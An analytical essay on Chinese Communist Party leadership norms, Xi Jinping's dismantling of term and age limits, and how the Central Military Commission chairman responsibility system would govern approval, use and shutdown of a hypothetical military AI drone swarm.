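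A more innocent explanation is that the party enlarged the committee to make room for every Politburo member young enough to move up. Fewsmith replies that the party should then have done the same in 2012. Instead the committee shrank to seven, leaving out Li Yuanchao, Wang Yang and Liu Yandong, who all met the age limit. Li and Wang were protégés of Hu. Czin (2025) points out in *Burying Deng* that the party charter has never fixed the size of its top bodies. Leaders can therefore bargain over the number of seats as well as who fills them.

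Jiang remained influential for years after he left the party leadership in 2002. State media ranked him second in the party hierarchy throughout Hu's tenure. In 2006 Hu had Chen Liangyu, the Shanghai party secretary whom Jiang had promoted, arrested for corruption. But at the 2007 party congress Jiang's allies took over the discipline commission, the police ministry and the commission that oversees the courts and security services, so Hu could not investigate any more of them. In 2012 at least three of the seven new Standing Committee members came from Jiang's network. Nathan had counted the silence of retired leaders among the achievements of 2002, but the most powerful of them, Deng, Chen Yun and Li Xiannian, had died by then.

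Gueorguiev and Shirk see the bargaining between current and retired leaders as a useful restraint, but Fewsmith sees it as paralysis. In his account, Jiang controlled the main appointments, Hu set the tone, and neither could govern effectively.

### Whether the theory explains the handovers

Jiang's departure in 2002 is hard for Fewsmith to explain. In the debate with Nathan, he wrote that Jiang had never been more powerful than on the day he stepped down as general secretary, but also that Jiang lacked the power to stay on or install a crony, and that Deng's wishes prevailed. Yet Deng had been dead for five years and could not enforce his wishes. The balance of power at the time probably does not fully explain why a leader at the height of his power handed over his main office on schedule to a man he did not choose.

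Jiang may have agreed to leave in exchange for the extra seats and two more years in charge of the military commission. Even then, he would have had little reason to make such a bargain unless staying had become difficult.

Fewsmith finds Hu's departure in 2012 easier to explain, because Hu had few allies at the top and could hardly have stayed. Czin thinks Hu lacked either the skill or the desire to keep even the military post. Fewsmith also doubts that the handover was as orderly as it looked. Bo Xilai had apparently talked with the Standing Committee member in charge of security and a vice-chairman of the military commission about overturning the choice of Xi. But the details are unknown, and the charge of conspiracy comes from Xi, who won the struggle.

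The age limit is a bigger problem for the critics. The limit of 68 that Jiang had used against Li Ruihuan ended the career of Zeng Qinghong, the aide Jiang had wanted as his heir, at the 2007 congress, which Fewsmith himself thinks strengthened Jiang. Wang Qishan also lost his seat to the limit in 2017, though Xi softened the loss by making him vice-president of the state. If age limits merely followed the balance of power, the cut-off should have moved when the balance did, but it stayed at 68 for the Standing Committee through three congresses. Asia Society's *Raising the Curtain on China's 20th Party Congress* reports that some scholars found the leadership had followed its customs on age and succession with very little variation for at least two decades before 2017.

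These cases all concern a leader's colleagues. The LSE article accepts that the age norm held for ordinary members of the Standing Committee but finds the record inconclusive for general secretaries, since Jiang exempted himself while Hu retired at 69. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the critics make. The limits bound a strong leader's allies, but Jiang was the only strong leader who gave up the party's top post on time, and he kept command of the army.

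The theory can also become circular, because a critic can call a leader weak when he obeys a limit and strong when he breaks it. For example, in a late 2016 article, Torigian cited press reports that Xi would change the age ceiling at the next congress and decline to name a successor. He added that the institutional school might still be right, but that Deng would deserve no credit if the norms held. Xi then named no successor but kept the ceiling. Torigian's argument could fit that result and almost any other.

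Fewsmith's list of key posts can keep the argument from being circular. If observers count beforehand how many of those posts a leader's followers hold, they can test the theory's prediction that a leader who controls most of the posts will not give up power just because a rule requires it. By this test, Jiang's exit in 2002 counts against the theory and Xi's third term counts for it, though two cases are too few to settle the question.

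Supporters of the institutional view can also object to the third-party test. The party has held its congresses on schedule, even through the turmoil around 1989, though no court could have made it do so. A rule can survive without an outside enforcer if nobody expects to gain by breaking it. Nathan defined an institution in roughly those terms in his reply to Fewsmith. The critics' best answer is that a leader loses far less by holding a congress on time than by retiring. Czin observes that the party's most explicit rules, such as the political calendar, were its least important, while the most important were only tacit. He calls the institutions a façade but grants that the rules "did shape and channel elite politics for a time".

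### What a weaker leader would do

Pei does not think Xi's rise was inevitable. If the party had chosen Li Keqiang in 2007, he says, China would have had another Hu Jintao, and the limits might have lasted longer. He thinks the system regularly produces colourless leaders as well as domineering ones.

Both sides would expect a leader weaker than Xi to share power, because his colleagues would force him to. They disagree about whether the old limits would then return and hold. If Shirk is right that authoritarian systems alternate between personal and collective rule, the next leader's colleagues could revive fixed terms, retirement ages and the early naming of an heir. The National Interest's *There’s More to China’s Politics than Xi Jinping* also considers a return to more familiar patterns of succession possible, because Xi will eventually die and loyalty to him will not qualify people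 for office for long.

Fewsmith's theory implies that a weak successor would begin by putting followers into key posts. He would become the next strong leader if this worked. Otherwise he would preside over a stalemate like Hu's, and the party might again welcome someone who promised to end it. Fewsmith also expects the groups that Xi has shut out to mount a challenge eventually, perhaps when Xi dies. Czin thinks collective leadership is unlikely to return, because norms are hard to restore once a leader has broken them. Pei expects large swings, and thinks that the more damage Xi does, the more likely China is to turn towards openness.

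Choosing an heir could cause trouble before Xi leaves. Asia Society's *Xi Jinping’s Succession Dilemma* argues that if he named one, officials close to that person would gain power and the rest would lose it, which could divide the elite he depends on. If he chose an outsider, his allies might all feel threatened and unite against the newcomer.

The clearest evidence would come from cases where the rules hurt the new leader. If the institutional view is right, he will retire on schedule even after his own people have filled the key posts, and he will lose close allies to the age limit, as Jiang lost Zeng. If Fewsmith is right, the age limit will change whenever a change would remove a rival, and the leader will stay in office once he is strong enough to do so. Even a written term limit for the general secretary would be weak evidence of a binding rule until a strong leader had obeyed it.

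Such a test may be years away. *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* (Loo, 2026) reports that the next congress will meet in the second half of 2027 and that many people expect Xi to seek a fourth term.

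## What Xi changed after 2012, and the case that the party chose it

Xi became general secretary and chairman of the Central Military Commission in November 2012, and president the following March. Over the next ten years he removed most of the limits that had applied to Jiang and Hu. Only one of them, the two-term limit on the presidency, was a precise written rule.

| Date | Change | Earlier limit | Written or customary |
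|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | Xi chairs new party bodies | Division of portfolios among Standing Committee members | Principle written, actual division customary |
| 2014–15 | Prosecution of Zhou Yongkang | Exemption of retired Standing Committee members | Customary |
| October 2016 | Xi becomes the "core" | General secretary as first among equals | Customary |
| October 2017 | No heir and no straw poll | Early choice of a successor, advisory vote by senior officials | Customary |
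| March 2018 | Repeal of the presidential term limit | Two terms as president | Written, in the state constitution |
| October 2022 | Third term, Standing Committee of allies | Two terms as general secretary, retirement at 68, a say for retired leaders | Customary |

The political scientist Dan Slater, writing in 2003 about Malaysia's prime minister Mahathir Mohamad, described three ways a leader can build personal power inside a strong party: pack posts with supporters, rig the rules, or circumvent rivals by moving decisions to bodies he controls. Both Gueorguiev and Wallace (2018), in *Is Xi Jinping now a 'leader for life,' like Mao?*, apply Slater's list to Xi, who began by moving decisions to new bodies he controlled.

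### New bodies and fallen leaders

By 2016 Xi held 12 top posts. According to Gueorguiev, seven of them had belonged to Hu, and to Jiang before him. The other five were new and covered national security, "comprehensively deepening reforms", network security, military reform and the PLA's joint operations. The group on deepening reforms could take up anything from financial markets to pollution rules, including matters that other Standing Committee members had run. The national security commission gave Xi indirect control over domestic security without formally taking that portfolio from a colleague.

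No rule or custom barred a general secretary from creating such bodies, and party leaders since Mao had used them to get around opponents. Xi also left some posts to others, including the National Energy Commission, which his first premier, Li Keqiang, kept. Accounts differ on who held the economic portfolio before Xi. Asia Society's *How Xi Jinping Changed Politics in China* reports that he took it from the premier in 2013, but Gueorguiev lists the party's economic group among the posts Hu had held.

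Zhou Yongkang oversaw the police and courts on Hu's Standing Committee until 2012. In 2015 a court sentenced him to life in prison for corruption. Wallace writes that going after Zhou broke a norm of sparing retired leaders of his rank. Gueorguiev thinks the norm also protected the wider Politburo, but that seems too broad, since Hu had Chen Liangyu arrested in 2006 while Chen was a member. Either way, the scale of the anti-corruption campaign was new. The party punished 35 full and alternate members of the 2012 Central Committee for corruption, compared with four during all of Hu's tenure. Wallace and Gueorguiev point out that the campaign made it riskier for Xi to retire, because a successor could do to him or his associates what he had done to Zhou.

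In October 2016 the Central Committee named Xi its core. The title carried no defined powers and no rule barred it, but Hu had never held it. A year later the party congress wrote Xi's name and doctrine into the charter, where Deng's name had been added only after his death. The new Politburo then declared at its first meeting that centralised, unified leadership was the party's highest leadership principle, although ten years earlier the party had defined collective leadership as a safeguard against arbitrary decisions by one man.

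### The missing heir and the 2018 repeal

By custom, someone young enough to succeed Xi in 2022 should have joined the Standing Committee at the 2017 congress, but nobody did. Sun Zhengcai, a protégé of Hu in his early fifties and an obvious candidate, had fallen from power a few months earlier. Everyone on the new committee would be too old by 2022 to start two terms under the age custom. Winston Lord, a former American ambassador to China, told Asia Society that the delay helped Xi because a named heir would have made him something of a lame duck, whereas several hopefuls would compete to show their loyalty.

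The party also replaced the advisory ballots of 2007 and 2012 with interviews. Xi met nearly 60 current and retired leaders one at a time, and his colleagues interviewed another 290 ministers and senior officers. The state news agency, Xinhua, said that Zhou, Sun and Hu's former chief aide, Ling Jihua, had rigged votes under the old method, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Xi Jinping's end to China's collective leadership model was years in the making*. That explanation is awkward for Xi because many people believe he became Hu's successor by winning the 2007 ballot.

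In the old ballots, as Gueorguiev describes them, the Standing Committee drew up the list and officials marked the names they did not want. These were hardly free elections, but officials could object in secret. An official in an interview has to state his objection directly to a superior, and he can't find out how many others share it.

On 11 March 2018 the National People's Congress voted by 2,958 to 2, with three abstentions, to remove the two-term limit on the presidency from the state constitution. Xi did not strictly need the change, because he could have given the presidency to an ally in 2023 and stayed on as general secretary and chairman of the Central Military Commission, posts with no written term limit. Gueorguiev therefore thinks the repeal did more to signal Xi's intentions than to make them possible. The signal was also risky, since it gave any opponents almost five years'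 warning.

State media insisted the next day that the repeal did not mean lifetime tenure or an end to the retirement system. Few people outside China believed this. Wallace reports that most China watchers had expected Xi to leave after ten years, as Hu had, but that after the proposal they generally agreed he would stay. He adds that political scientists use this kind of amendment to measure how far a regime's power has become concentrated in one leader. The constitution still limits the premier to two terms.

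### The third term

The party also signaled that the age custom was weakening. In November 2021 the Central Committee adopted a resolution on the party's history, only the third in a century. In it, the committee told the party to abandon its "focus on age" when selecting officials, according to the summary in China Policy's *resolution on major achievements and historical experience of the Party*.

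Eleven months later, Xi took a third term as general secretary at 69. Li Keqiang and Wang Yang lost their seats at 67, a year before custom required them to go. Hu Chunhua, who had nine years left, dropped out of the Politburo. All three had run economic policy at national level and had no obvious tie to Xi's earlier career. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told the Polish news agency PAP that Xi had thrown out every norm on promotion, including the expectation that a premier would first serve as vice-premier (*Xi Jinping dożywotnim przywódcą Chin*, Gazeta Prawna). Li Qiang, the incoming premier, had not served as vice-premier.

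Xi personally consulted only 30 people about the new line-up, about half as many as in 2017. None were party elders, according to a Xinhua account cited by the South China Morning Post. This ended the old bargaining with retired leaders. Xi's confidants now filled the Standing Committee, which also ended the balance of factions that Cheng Li had described in 2012.

Minxin Pei, writing for Project Syndicate just before the congress, took Xi's third term as proof that the structure Deng built had been hollow. This does not explain why so many people who had benefited from the structure let Xi dismantle it, though they may have stopped wanting it.

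### The case that the party asked for a strong leader

Gueorguiev makes this argument most directly. He writes that Xi proved better at building his own power than his peers had expected, "but it was a strongman they asked for". His main evidence is from 2012, when the leadership cut the Standing Committee from nine seats to seven and gave five of them to people who would have to retire in 2017. Xi therefore had fewer colleagues to persuade, and most of them would soon leave. Hu also handed over the party and the army together, which Jiang had not done.

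The mood in 2012 also fits the view that the party chose a strong leader. Factional conflict was so open that rumours of an armed coup circulated before the congress, and Xi disappeared from public view for two weeks in September. Members of the elite complained openly about corruption, pollution, government debt and the loss of belief in the party's ideas. Some hoped liberal reform would fix these problems, and the other obvious remedy was a strong leader.

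Gueorguiev also draws on Slater's broader argument that authoritarian institutions exist mainly to help a regime dominate its opponents, and only secondarily, if at all, to prevent one-man rule. On this view, officials who cared most about the party's survival could sensibly give up some collective leadership to get a party that worked.

The party gives much the same diagnosis in its own texts. In the 2021 resolution, the Central Committee wrote that lax and weak governance had allowed inaction and corruption to spread before Xi took over. It said officials had formed cliques, manipulated votes and pretended to comply with central policy while doing as they liked. Elsewhere in the resolution it praised Hu's record, and it did not blame him by name. Xi told the 2022 congress that many people inside and outside the party had been worried about its future when he took power. The Central Committee's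 October 2026 resolution on party discipline again describes a time when party leadership had become weak and hollow.

Several academics accept much of this account. Xiaoyu Pu, a political scientist at the University of Nevada, told the South China Morning Post that fragmentation and gridlock had become especially severe under Hu. Experts interviewed for the same article thought Xi could not have gone so far without a consensus against divided authority. Shirk, who defends the earlier limits, described the same problems, so the discontent was probably real rather than invented later by Xi's propagandists.

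It is harder to show that discontent led the party to ask for Xi's kind of rule. The party texts date from years after he took power, when he controlled what the party published about its past. The decisions of 2012 are better evidence because they were made before he had that control, but Fewsmith's account of that year's appointments suggests that Jiang's faction may simply have beaten Hu's.

Gueorguiev himself quotes Fewsmith's 2013 comment that the concentration of Jiang's allies might "ironically" allow Xi to become a much stronger leader than Hu. If Fewsmith was right, the winners of 2012 strengthened Xi by accident while pursuing other goals, and the party did not really choose a strongman.

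### What the elite could still refuse

Even if the leaders of 2012 wanted a strong general secretary, they would have expected him to leave after ten years, as Hu did. Agreeing to a powerful leader for ten years was a much smaller step than agreeing to one with no end date.

The elite also had some ability to say no in 2012, but it shrank as Xi asked for more. In 2012, Jiang and Hu each had followers in high office, senior officials still voted in straw polls, and Li Keqiang was available as an alternative. By March 2018, the straw polls were gone, Sun Zhengcai was about to go on trial, and the party had punished dozens of Central Committee members. In 2022, Xi did not consult the elders.

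This doesn't prove that people objected. Gueorguiev thinks the real restraint on a leader in a one-party state is the danger that colleagues will turn on him, and that Xi's slow, careful methods show Xi took this danger seriously. Since no revolt came, perhaps most of the elite could tolerate what he was doing. But people who disagree will also keep quiet if the first to speak would be ruined. Gueorguiev warns that under personal rule any objection to a nominee or a policy can look like an objection to Xi.

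The 2018 vote cannot settle whether the party chose this change, because the deputies would have passed the repeal almost unanimously even if they all had doubts. The party controls who becomes a deputy, and its Central Committee had already backed the constitutional revision. The Central Committee's election of the Politburo and the general secretary is inconclusive for the same reason. Brookings' *Purges, personnel, and policy* explains that the senior leaders choose the Central Committee through private negotiations before it formally elects them.

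Delegates can reject some candidates in party elections, though nobody stood against Xi in 2017. The leadership nominated more people for the Central Committee that year than there were seats, which let delegates eliminate about 8 per cent of the candidates.

The Central Committee's endorsement of 33 expulsions in October 2026 is also weak evidence of real support for Xi's campaign, because the members who gave it had just watched many of their colleagues disappear. Chen Gang of the National University of Singapore told Loo that the endorsement meant the party as a whole backed the campaign, but Xi himself seems to have doubts. In a speech published the same month, he complained of officials who proclaim their loyalty and then act on their own account, according to EFE's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín* (2026).

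The argument that the party consented is therefore strongest for 2012, when much of the elite was unhappy with collective rule and could have picked someone else. It is much weaker for 2018 and 2022. Xi may have had majority support in both years, but no procedure existed that would have shown if he lacked it.

### One man's authority as a collective decision

The party has never announced that it gave up collective leadership, and it doesn't need to, because democratic centralism allows it to present obedience to Xi as obedience to a group. The Central Committee restated the principle in its resolution of October 2026: individual members obey their organisation, the minority obeys the majority, lower bodies obey higher ones, and everybody obeys the National Congress and the Central Committee.

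Xi's authority follows from the fourth part. The Central Committee is a collective body, and in 2016 it decided that Xi was its core. Every member then had to accept that decision without further argument, so anyone who questions Xi's position, even politely, is defying the Central Committee. In its 2021 resolution, the Central Committee called the decision to establish that position the "common will" of the party, the army and the people.

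The party's language has also changed. Under Hu, the party credited new doctrines to "collective wisdom" instead of attaching his name to them. The 2026 resolution uses the same phrase to describe a doctrine of party-building that bears Xi's name.

Officials have also described the drafting of that resolution in two ways. Xinhua's *Xi plays decisive role in drafting CPC leadership's resolution* (2026) quotes the head of the Central Committee's policy research office, who said Xi played the "decisive role", planning the resolution personally and setting its overall vision. Xi's own explanation to the Central Committee was more modest. He said he had chaired a drafting group that worked under the Standing Committee. Sixteen institutions had studied 23 topics, a draft had gone out for comment to people including some retired comrades, and the Standing Committee had met three times and the Politburo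 twice to revise it. Both descriptions can be accurate. A leader who consults widely gains information and gives others a share in the result, but he can still have the last word.

Below the top leadership, the party applies collective decision-making more literally. Under the same resolution, party secretaries must speak last in meetings, may not substitute their own opinion for the committee's, and may not require subordinates to uphold their personal authority, the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported. Revised rules for local committees go further, according to IANS's *China revises rules for local leadership, implements personal accountability for decision-making failures*. Members can be held responsible for serious errors for life, but the party may spare those who objected at the time.

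These rules resemble Deng's proposals of 1980 but, unlike them, require party members to uphold one man's authority by name, while their own secretaries may not ask for the same. The newspaper of the party's discipline commission made both demands in a November 2026 article on how committees should make decisions. It called the unified leadership of the party centre the highest principle, then told committees to settle major questions collectively.

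In principle, Xi's colleagues could use the doctrine against him. If the Central Committee made him its core, a majority of its members could take the title away, and he would then have to obey like everyone else. But organising that majority would mostly involve acts that the 2026 resolution again lists as offences, such as forming cliques, canvassing for votes and making improper comments about the central leadership.

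### Xi's position before the next congress

Xi now faces no term limit in any of his three top posts. He will be 74 at the 2027 congress, where most analysts expect him to take a fourth term. Rumours that he was losing control spread in 2025. *Terminal Authority* (Ajirotutu, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) examined the evidence from that spring and summer and found no visible sign that his personal authority had seriously eroded.

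He still has no recognised heir. Xulio Ríos, a Spanish specialist on China, told EFE that the vice-premier Ding Xuexiang, 64, was worth watching but that nothing conclusive marked him out. The Chinese writer Deng Yuwen thinks an heir is unlikely to emerge before the congress. In an essay reprinted in Fakti.bg's *Xi Jinping knows what kind of successor he is looking for*, he points to officials born in the 1970s who are becoming provincial governors. Gueorguiev found only two people born in that decade among the 376 full and alternate members of the 2017 Central Committee. The new governors may be the right age to take over in the 2030s, but Xi has had little time to test them. Deccan Herald's *China Leadership* reports that censors in China suppress speculation about Xi's future, which makes public debate about the choice impossible.

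Analysts at the Asia Society, cited by EFE, warn that Xi's dominance does not make him all-powerful in a party of about 100 million members. He has purged many of his own allies and most of the senior generals, and the Brookings researchers Jonathan Czin and Allie Matthias think he will find it easier to replace them than to trust their replacements. Ruby Osman of the Tony Blair Institute takes a more favourable view in The Korea Times' *What to know about China's plenum* (2026). She thinks the discipline campaign now aims less to remove rivals than to build a system that can carry on Xi's priorities under later leaders.

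Such a system might make it easier for Xi to leave one day. In 2018 Gueorguiev thought Xi might already be safe enough to retire because the party charter included his name, though this would not protect his family, friends or policies. The purges since then have given more people a reason to take revenge on his family and friends.

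## The case that military AI would answer to the chairman

Xi had less collective leadership to remove in the army than in the party, because the army's rules already put one man in charge. Party committees are meant to decide major questions together, but under the chairman responsibility system the head of the Central Military Commission has the final say, as Kou (2017) explains in *Xi Jinping in Command*. On the simplest view, if the chairman decides every major military question, he also decides what the army's AI may do, at least when the question is important enough to reach him.

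### From one sentence to a body of rules

The chairman responsibility system began as a sentence in the 1982 state constitution. Kou thinks it worked normally under Deng, who had a war record. Jiang and Hu had no military experience and relied on the vice-chairmen, who were career officers. Mulvenon writes in *The Yuan Stops Here* (2015) that by late 2014 the Chinese military media were contrasting Xi's way of running the army with an earlier "vice-chairman responsibility system".

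Xi started to build on that sentence as soon as he took over. In November 2012 the commission held its first executive meeting under him and wrote the chairman responsibility system into its internal work rules. The rules are not public. Snape (2026), in *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge*, relies on a 2018 article by Ou Jianping in a Chinese journal on leadership, which lists the matters that need the chairman's approval:

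- military operations and the command of troops
- the appointment, removal, reward and punishment of senior officers
- the research, development and import of major weapons and equipment
- significant changes to the army's structure and staffing
- the military budget, spending on major projects and the disposal of major assets
- major military activities
- important exchanges with foreign armed forces

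He must also review and sign every official document issued in the commission's name.

The chairman also controls the commission's meetings. He must approve every executive or enlarged meeting and its agenda in advance, and he either chairs it himself or picks a vice-chairman to do so. A general with doubts about a weapons programme could therefore raise them formally only if the chairman agreed to put the subject on the agenda. Vice-chairmen and ordinary members also need his permission to leave Beijing to inspect troops.

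The chairman's right to decide is of little use if he doesn't know what is going on. In 2014 an opinion, a type of Chinese policy document, set out three working mechanisms to address this. Under the mechanism for requests and reports, a lower party organisation must ask a designated higher one for instructions on certain matters, then report back on how it carried them out. Inspection lets higher levels check whether units have obeyed and make them correct any failures. "Information services" are channels meant to supply the chairman with verified facts selected for their usefulness. Together the mechanisms should form a loop in which the chairman receives information, sends down a decision, and learns from further reports what happened to it.

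Until 2017 there was also a legal gap. The state constitution gave these powers to the chairman of the state commission, but the party charter did not mention the chairman responsibility system. The two commissions can have different chairmen in the months after a party congress, and Snape asks whether support could have gathered around the state commission's chairman if a crisis had come then. The 2017 congress wrote the system into the party charter. Two people could still hold the two posts for a few months, but officers could no longer argue that only the state commission's chairman had full authority.

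In November 2017 the commission issued another opinion on applying the system throughout the armed forces, and in 2018 it sent six inspection teams to check compliance. An officer can now be punished for breaching the system's procedures as well as for disobeying an order. Regulations on the party's work in the army followed in 2020. In an official interview about them, translated by the Washington research centre CSIS, the commission's political department said the chairman leads all the commission's work, commands all the armed forces and decides all major questions of defence. The regulations also assign responsibility for upholding the system at each level of the army.

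Ordinary law contains the same rule. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) gives the commission unified command of the armed forces and power over their strategy, personnel and weapons. Under the next article, the commission adopts the chairman responsibility system. Lowsen (2021) points out in *China's Updated National Defense Law* that the same revision ended the cabinet's joint leadership of defence mobilisation, the conversion of civilian assets to military use. In a war, those assets could well include commercial AI and the data centres that run it.

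### Guo Boxiong and Xu Caihou

The official reason for tightening the system is that two generals had taken over the chairman's power. Guo Boxiong and Xu Caihou joined the commission in 1999, when Jiang was chairman, and were its most important officers throughout Hu's tenure. By Kou's account, Guo controlled military command while Xu controlled political work and appointments. They also took bribes for promotions. A major general who once worked for Xu alleged that the post of military region commander cost 20 million yuan, though no official source has confirmed the figure. Kou concludes that the two men reduced Hu to a figurehead.

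The party expelled Xu in June 2014 and moved against Guo in 2015. It accused both of hollowing out the chairman responsibility system. Snape notes that the party often applies its rules retrospectively. Earlier chairmen had let their vice-chairmen run much of the army, and people may have thought this proper at the time.

The official story doesn't quite fit the dates either. Xi had the work rules revised in November 2012, more than a year before Xu fell, so the two cases cannot be the whole reason for the change. Mulvenon's *The Cult of Xi and the Rise of the CMC Chairman Responsibility System* (CMC stands for Central Military Commission) quotes an article in the Central Party School's newspaper that credited the system with defeating Zhang Guotao in the 1930s and Lin Biao, Mao's defence minister, in 1971, although both men fell long before the 1982 constitution.

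Even so, the chairman faced what Kou describes as a principal–agent problem, which arises when someone delegates work to people who know more about it than he does and who may want something different. A civilian chairman cannot easily tell whether his generals are giving him good advice, because he has no civilian staff to check it, like that of the American Office of the Secretary of Defense. Deng worried about this in 1992, when he removed a powerful general, Yang Baibing, from his military posts and made two ageing officers vice-chairmen together, so that neither could become too strong. That protected Jiang for a while, but it didn't give later chairmen a better way to find out what their generals were doing.

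### A shorter chain of command

Until 2016 the commission ran the army through four general departments, for staff work, politics, logistics and armaments. The department heads sat on the commission, and the departments sent orders to seven military regions. The departments had a great deal of autonomy, and the commission had few ways to supervise them. Snape cites the American specialists Joel Wuthnow and Phillip Saunders, who found that senior officers in the departments did not always respond to orders from the centre.

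On 11 January 2016 Xi split the four departments into 15 smaller bodies directly under the commission. Three weeks later he replaced the seven regions with five theatre commands. The Chinese state television series *强军之路* ("The road to a strong army", 2016) described full implementation of the chairman responsibility system as part of the reforms' political direction.

The retired Taiwanese officer Pan Jinzhang explains in *共軍深化改革對政治工作發展之探討* (2016) that the new army has two chains of authority. Orders to fight go from the commission to a theatre command and then to the troops. Administration, including training and equipment, goes from the commission to the army, navy or another service, and then to the troops. The navy might therefore maintain an AI drone system and train its crews while a theatre command decided where to send it, and only the commission would have authority over both.

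Xi also put military auditors and courts under the commission. They had worked under the general departments, which gave those departments influence over anyone investigating them. A new discipline inspection committee also answers to the commission.

The commission directs fighting from the joint operations centre. On 20 April 2016 Xi visited it in camouflage and took the commander-in-chief's seat, and the five theatre commanders briefed him by video. State media announced that he had a new title, "commander-in-chief" of the centre. *CCP Decision-Making and the 20th Party Congress* (Mulvenon, 2022) collects the reactions. Xu Guangyu, a retired Chinese major general, thought the title concerned combat, while the chairmanship covered managing and building up the forces. Andrei Chang, a military analyst, considered the new title more political than military and did not expect Xi to run the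 PLA from day to day. Mulvenon took the uniform as a sign of weakness, since leaders who are sure of their control over the army rarely need to dress as soldiers.

Later changes to the centre suggest that Xi's title was more than symbolic. The centre was at first part of the Joint Staff Department, one of the 15 new bodies, so a general stood between Xi and the officers on duty there. Snape finds that by 2022 it seems to have come directly under the commission. If so, the chairman can send an order to a theatre command without going through the Joint Staff Department.

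### Personal control or a system of rules

Mulvenon sees all this mainly as an effort to make the army obey Xi personally. In 2015 he called the system another part of Xi's drive to consolidate power, and noted that articles about it dealt with political loyalty and hardly mentioned wartime command. After the 2017 congress he found the language far more extravagant. In one circular, the commission told the army to follow Xi's orders and "never worry him". An analyst Mulvenon considered well sourced reported that Xi visited the commission's building at least twice a week, and that its members were merely passing some of Xi's own proposals.

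Mulvenon doubted that the propaganda proved much. He asked whether outsiders were too impressed by press releases, and whether constant demands for obedience might make officers wonder why Xi needed them. He also suggested that the system could give Xi a reason to stay after 2022. Xi did stay, but by then he had removed so many other limits that it is hard to say how much this reason mattered.

Snape does not dispute that the system strengthens Xi, but argues that it is also a working set of rules for what information the chairman receives, what he must approve and how his decisions reach the troops. The 2020 regulations, for instance, clarify which party organisation a unit answers to when it goes into battle under a theatre command. Rules like this were probably not written only to flatter Xi.

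The work rules support Snape on the important question of whether the system extends to operations. Mulvenon found little sign in 2015 that it did, but according to Ou's article, published three years later, operations and command are the first item on the chairman's list. However, Snape relies largely on documents, and she acknowledges that outsiders may not know whether the procedures work as intended. Mulvenon has some evidence of what Xi does, though only a single report that he visits twice a week.

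For military AI, the difference between the two readings matters most after Xi leaves office. If officers obey him because of his personal standing and his power to ruin them, his successor might inherit the title but not their obedience. If much of their obedience comes from the rules, the next chairman would also receive the reports, approve the major weapons and sit at the top of a short chain of command, and so would control the drone systems that Xi had controlled.

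### One AI system from approval to shutdown

Suppose the PLA wanted software that could direct 80 drones against ships near Taiwan. No published rule specifically covers such a system, so its route to approval and use must be inferred from the general rules on weapons and command.

The project would need the chairman's approval if it counted as developing a major weapon. A swarm built to attack warships probably would count, though the published accounts of the work rules do not define "major". The defence law lets the commission decide which weapons the forces should have, and the commission works with the cabinet on research and production. The commission's equipment department would presumably run the project. Xi has also signed the general rules the project would follow. According to Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military equipment research* (2025), they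 cover quality, costs, acceptance and secrecy, and took effect on 1 March 2025. He therefore shapes even projects too small to need his approval.

Next the developers would have to show that the software worked. Grevatt (2022), writing for the defence publisher Janes, reports that Xi signed regulations on testing and appraising military equipment in February 2022. Specialists would run the tests, and officials well below the chairman would probably sign the results. He might see a summary, but he would have to trust their judgement on whether the drones could tell a warship from a ferry.

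Buying the system would require a similar mix of signatures. In 2021, Xi signed procurement regulations meant to get the most needed weapons to the troops faster, according to CCAS's *New Regulations Signed by Chinese President Xi Jinping Permit Faster Acquisition*. Procurement officers would sign the contract. The chairman would have to approve the spending if the project was major, and the creation of a drone force if it significantly changed the army's structure. The navy or air force could then take delivery and train the crews.

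Under a policy approved by Xi and reported by Xinhua (2016), the Central Military Commission makes the army's main regulations, while theatre commands and services may make lesser rules within their own fields. If the commission ordered that no AI-controlled drone swarm could attack without permission from Beijing, the chairman would have to sign that order. A theatre command could probably decide how large an area the drones should search, or what confidence level the software must reach before it labels a ship as hostile. Even a technical setting like that confidence level could determine which ships the drones attack.

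In a war, the chairman would approve an operation using the swarm, and the order would pass through the joint operations centre to the Eastern Theatre Command, which is responsible for Taiwan, and then to the drone unit, where an officer would launch the swarm. The chairman might instead give the theatre commander permission in advance, for example to strike back if Chinese ships came under fire. The swarm would still be acting on the chairman's authority, but he would not have chosen the moment or the targets. A small exercise would probably not need his approval.

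While the system was in service, the unit would send reports up the chain of command, and the commission's inspectors could demand the unit's records. The inspectors could presumably find out whether an officer had launched drones without permission, but it is less clear that they could tell whether a software update had changed how the drones chose targets.

No public document states who may switch such a system off. Presumably anyone with the authority to order an operation may also end it, so the chairman could recall the drones through the operations centre or ban their further use. The theatre commander or the operator could probably stop them sooner. If the commander wanted to continue and the chairman wanted to stop, the rules would clearly favour the chairman. But his order would have no effect if the enemy had jammed the radio link. The drones would then follow the instructions they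 carried at launch, which the chairman might never have seen.

The chairman would most likely sign off on the start of the project, the main rules for the weapon's use, and any order to attack. Other people would sign the test results, the contract and many of the detailed instructions. The senior ones would owe him their jobs, since he approves their appointments. No other civilian leader would clearly have a part in decisions about the weapon's use. Jaehwan Lim writes in *プリンシパル・エージェント問題は解決されたか* ("Has the Principal–Agent Problem Been Solved?", 2025) that Xi's civilian colleagues are not allowed to deal with PLA matters and that no party body except the commission may interfere in managing the army.

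### What the chairman can attend to

The chairman can have authority over everything without being able to attend to all of it. Lim starts from the fact that leaders delegate because their time and expertise are limited. The people doing the work then learn things first and can decide what to pass on. This is especially hard to correct in armies, because no exercise fully reproduces combat, so even an attentive leader can't be sure how well his forces would perform. The same would be true of the 80 drones, which might pass every test and then behave differently when an enemy tried to deceive them.

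Lim regards the renewed emphasis on the chairman responsibility system as largely rhetoric. Xi reorganised the army's command on a huge scale but did little to strengthen outside supervision of the army. The Chinese press cannot investigate the PLA, and the army's own prosecutors handle its corruption cases in secret. Political commissars are also professional soldiers. A chairman without military experience therefore still tends to depend on a small group of senior officers, which is how Guo and Xu became so powerful.

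The reporting system also has weaknesses. In *习近平党建思想视域下请示报告制度的建构逻辑*, a study of the system across the party, Chen Peng and Xu Cenchen (2026) warn that information can arrive late or distorted. Snape adds that too many requests for instructions can create a backlog. She also says that questioning a decision on military reform could look like disloyalty to the chairman, which gives officers a good reason to withhold bad news. An engineer who found a fault in a weapon that Xi had personally approved might hesitate to report it.

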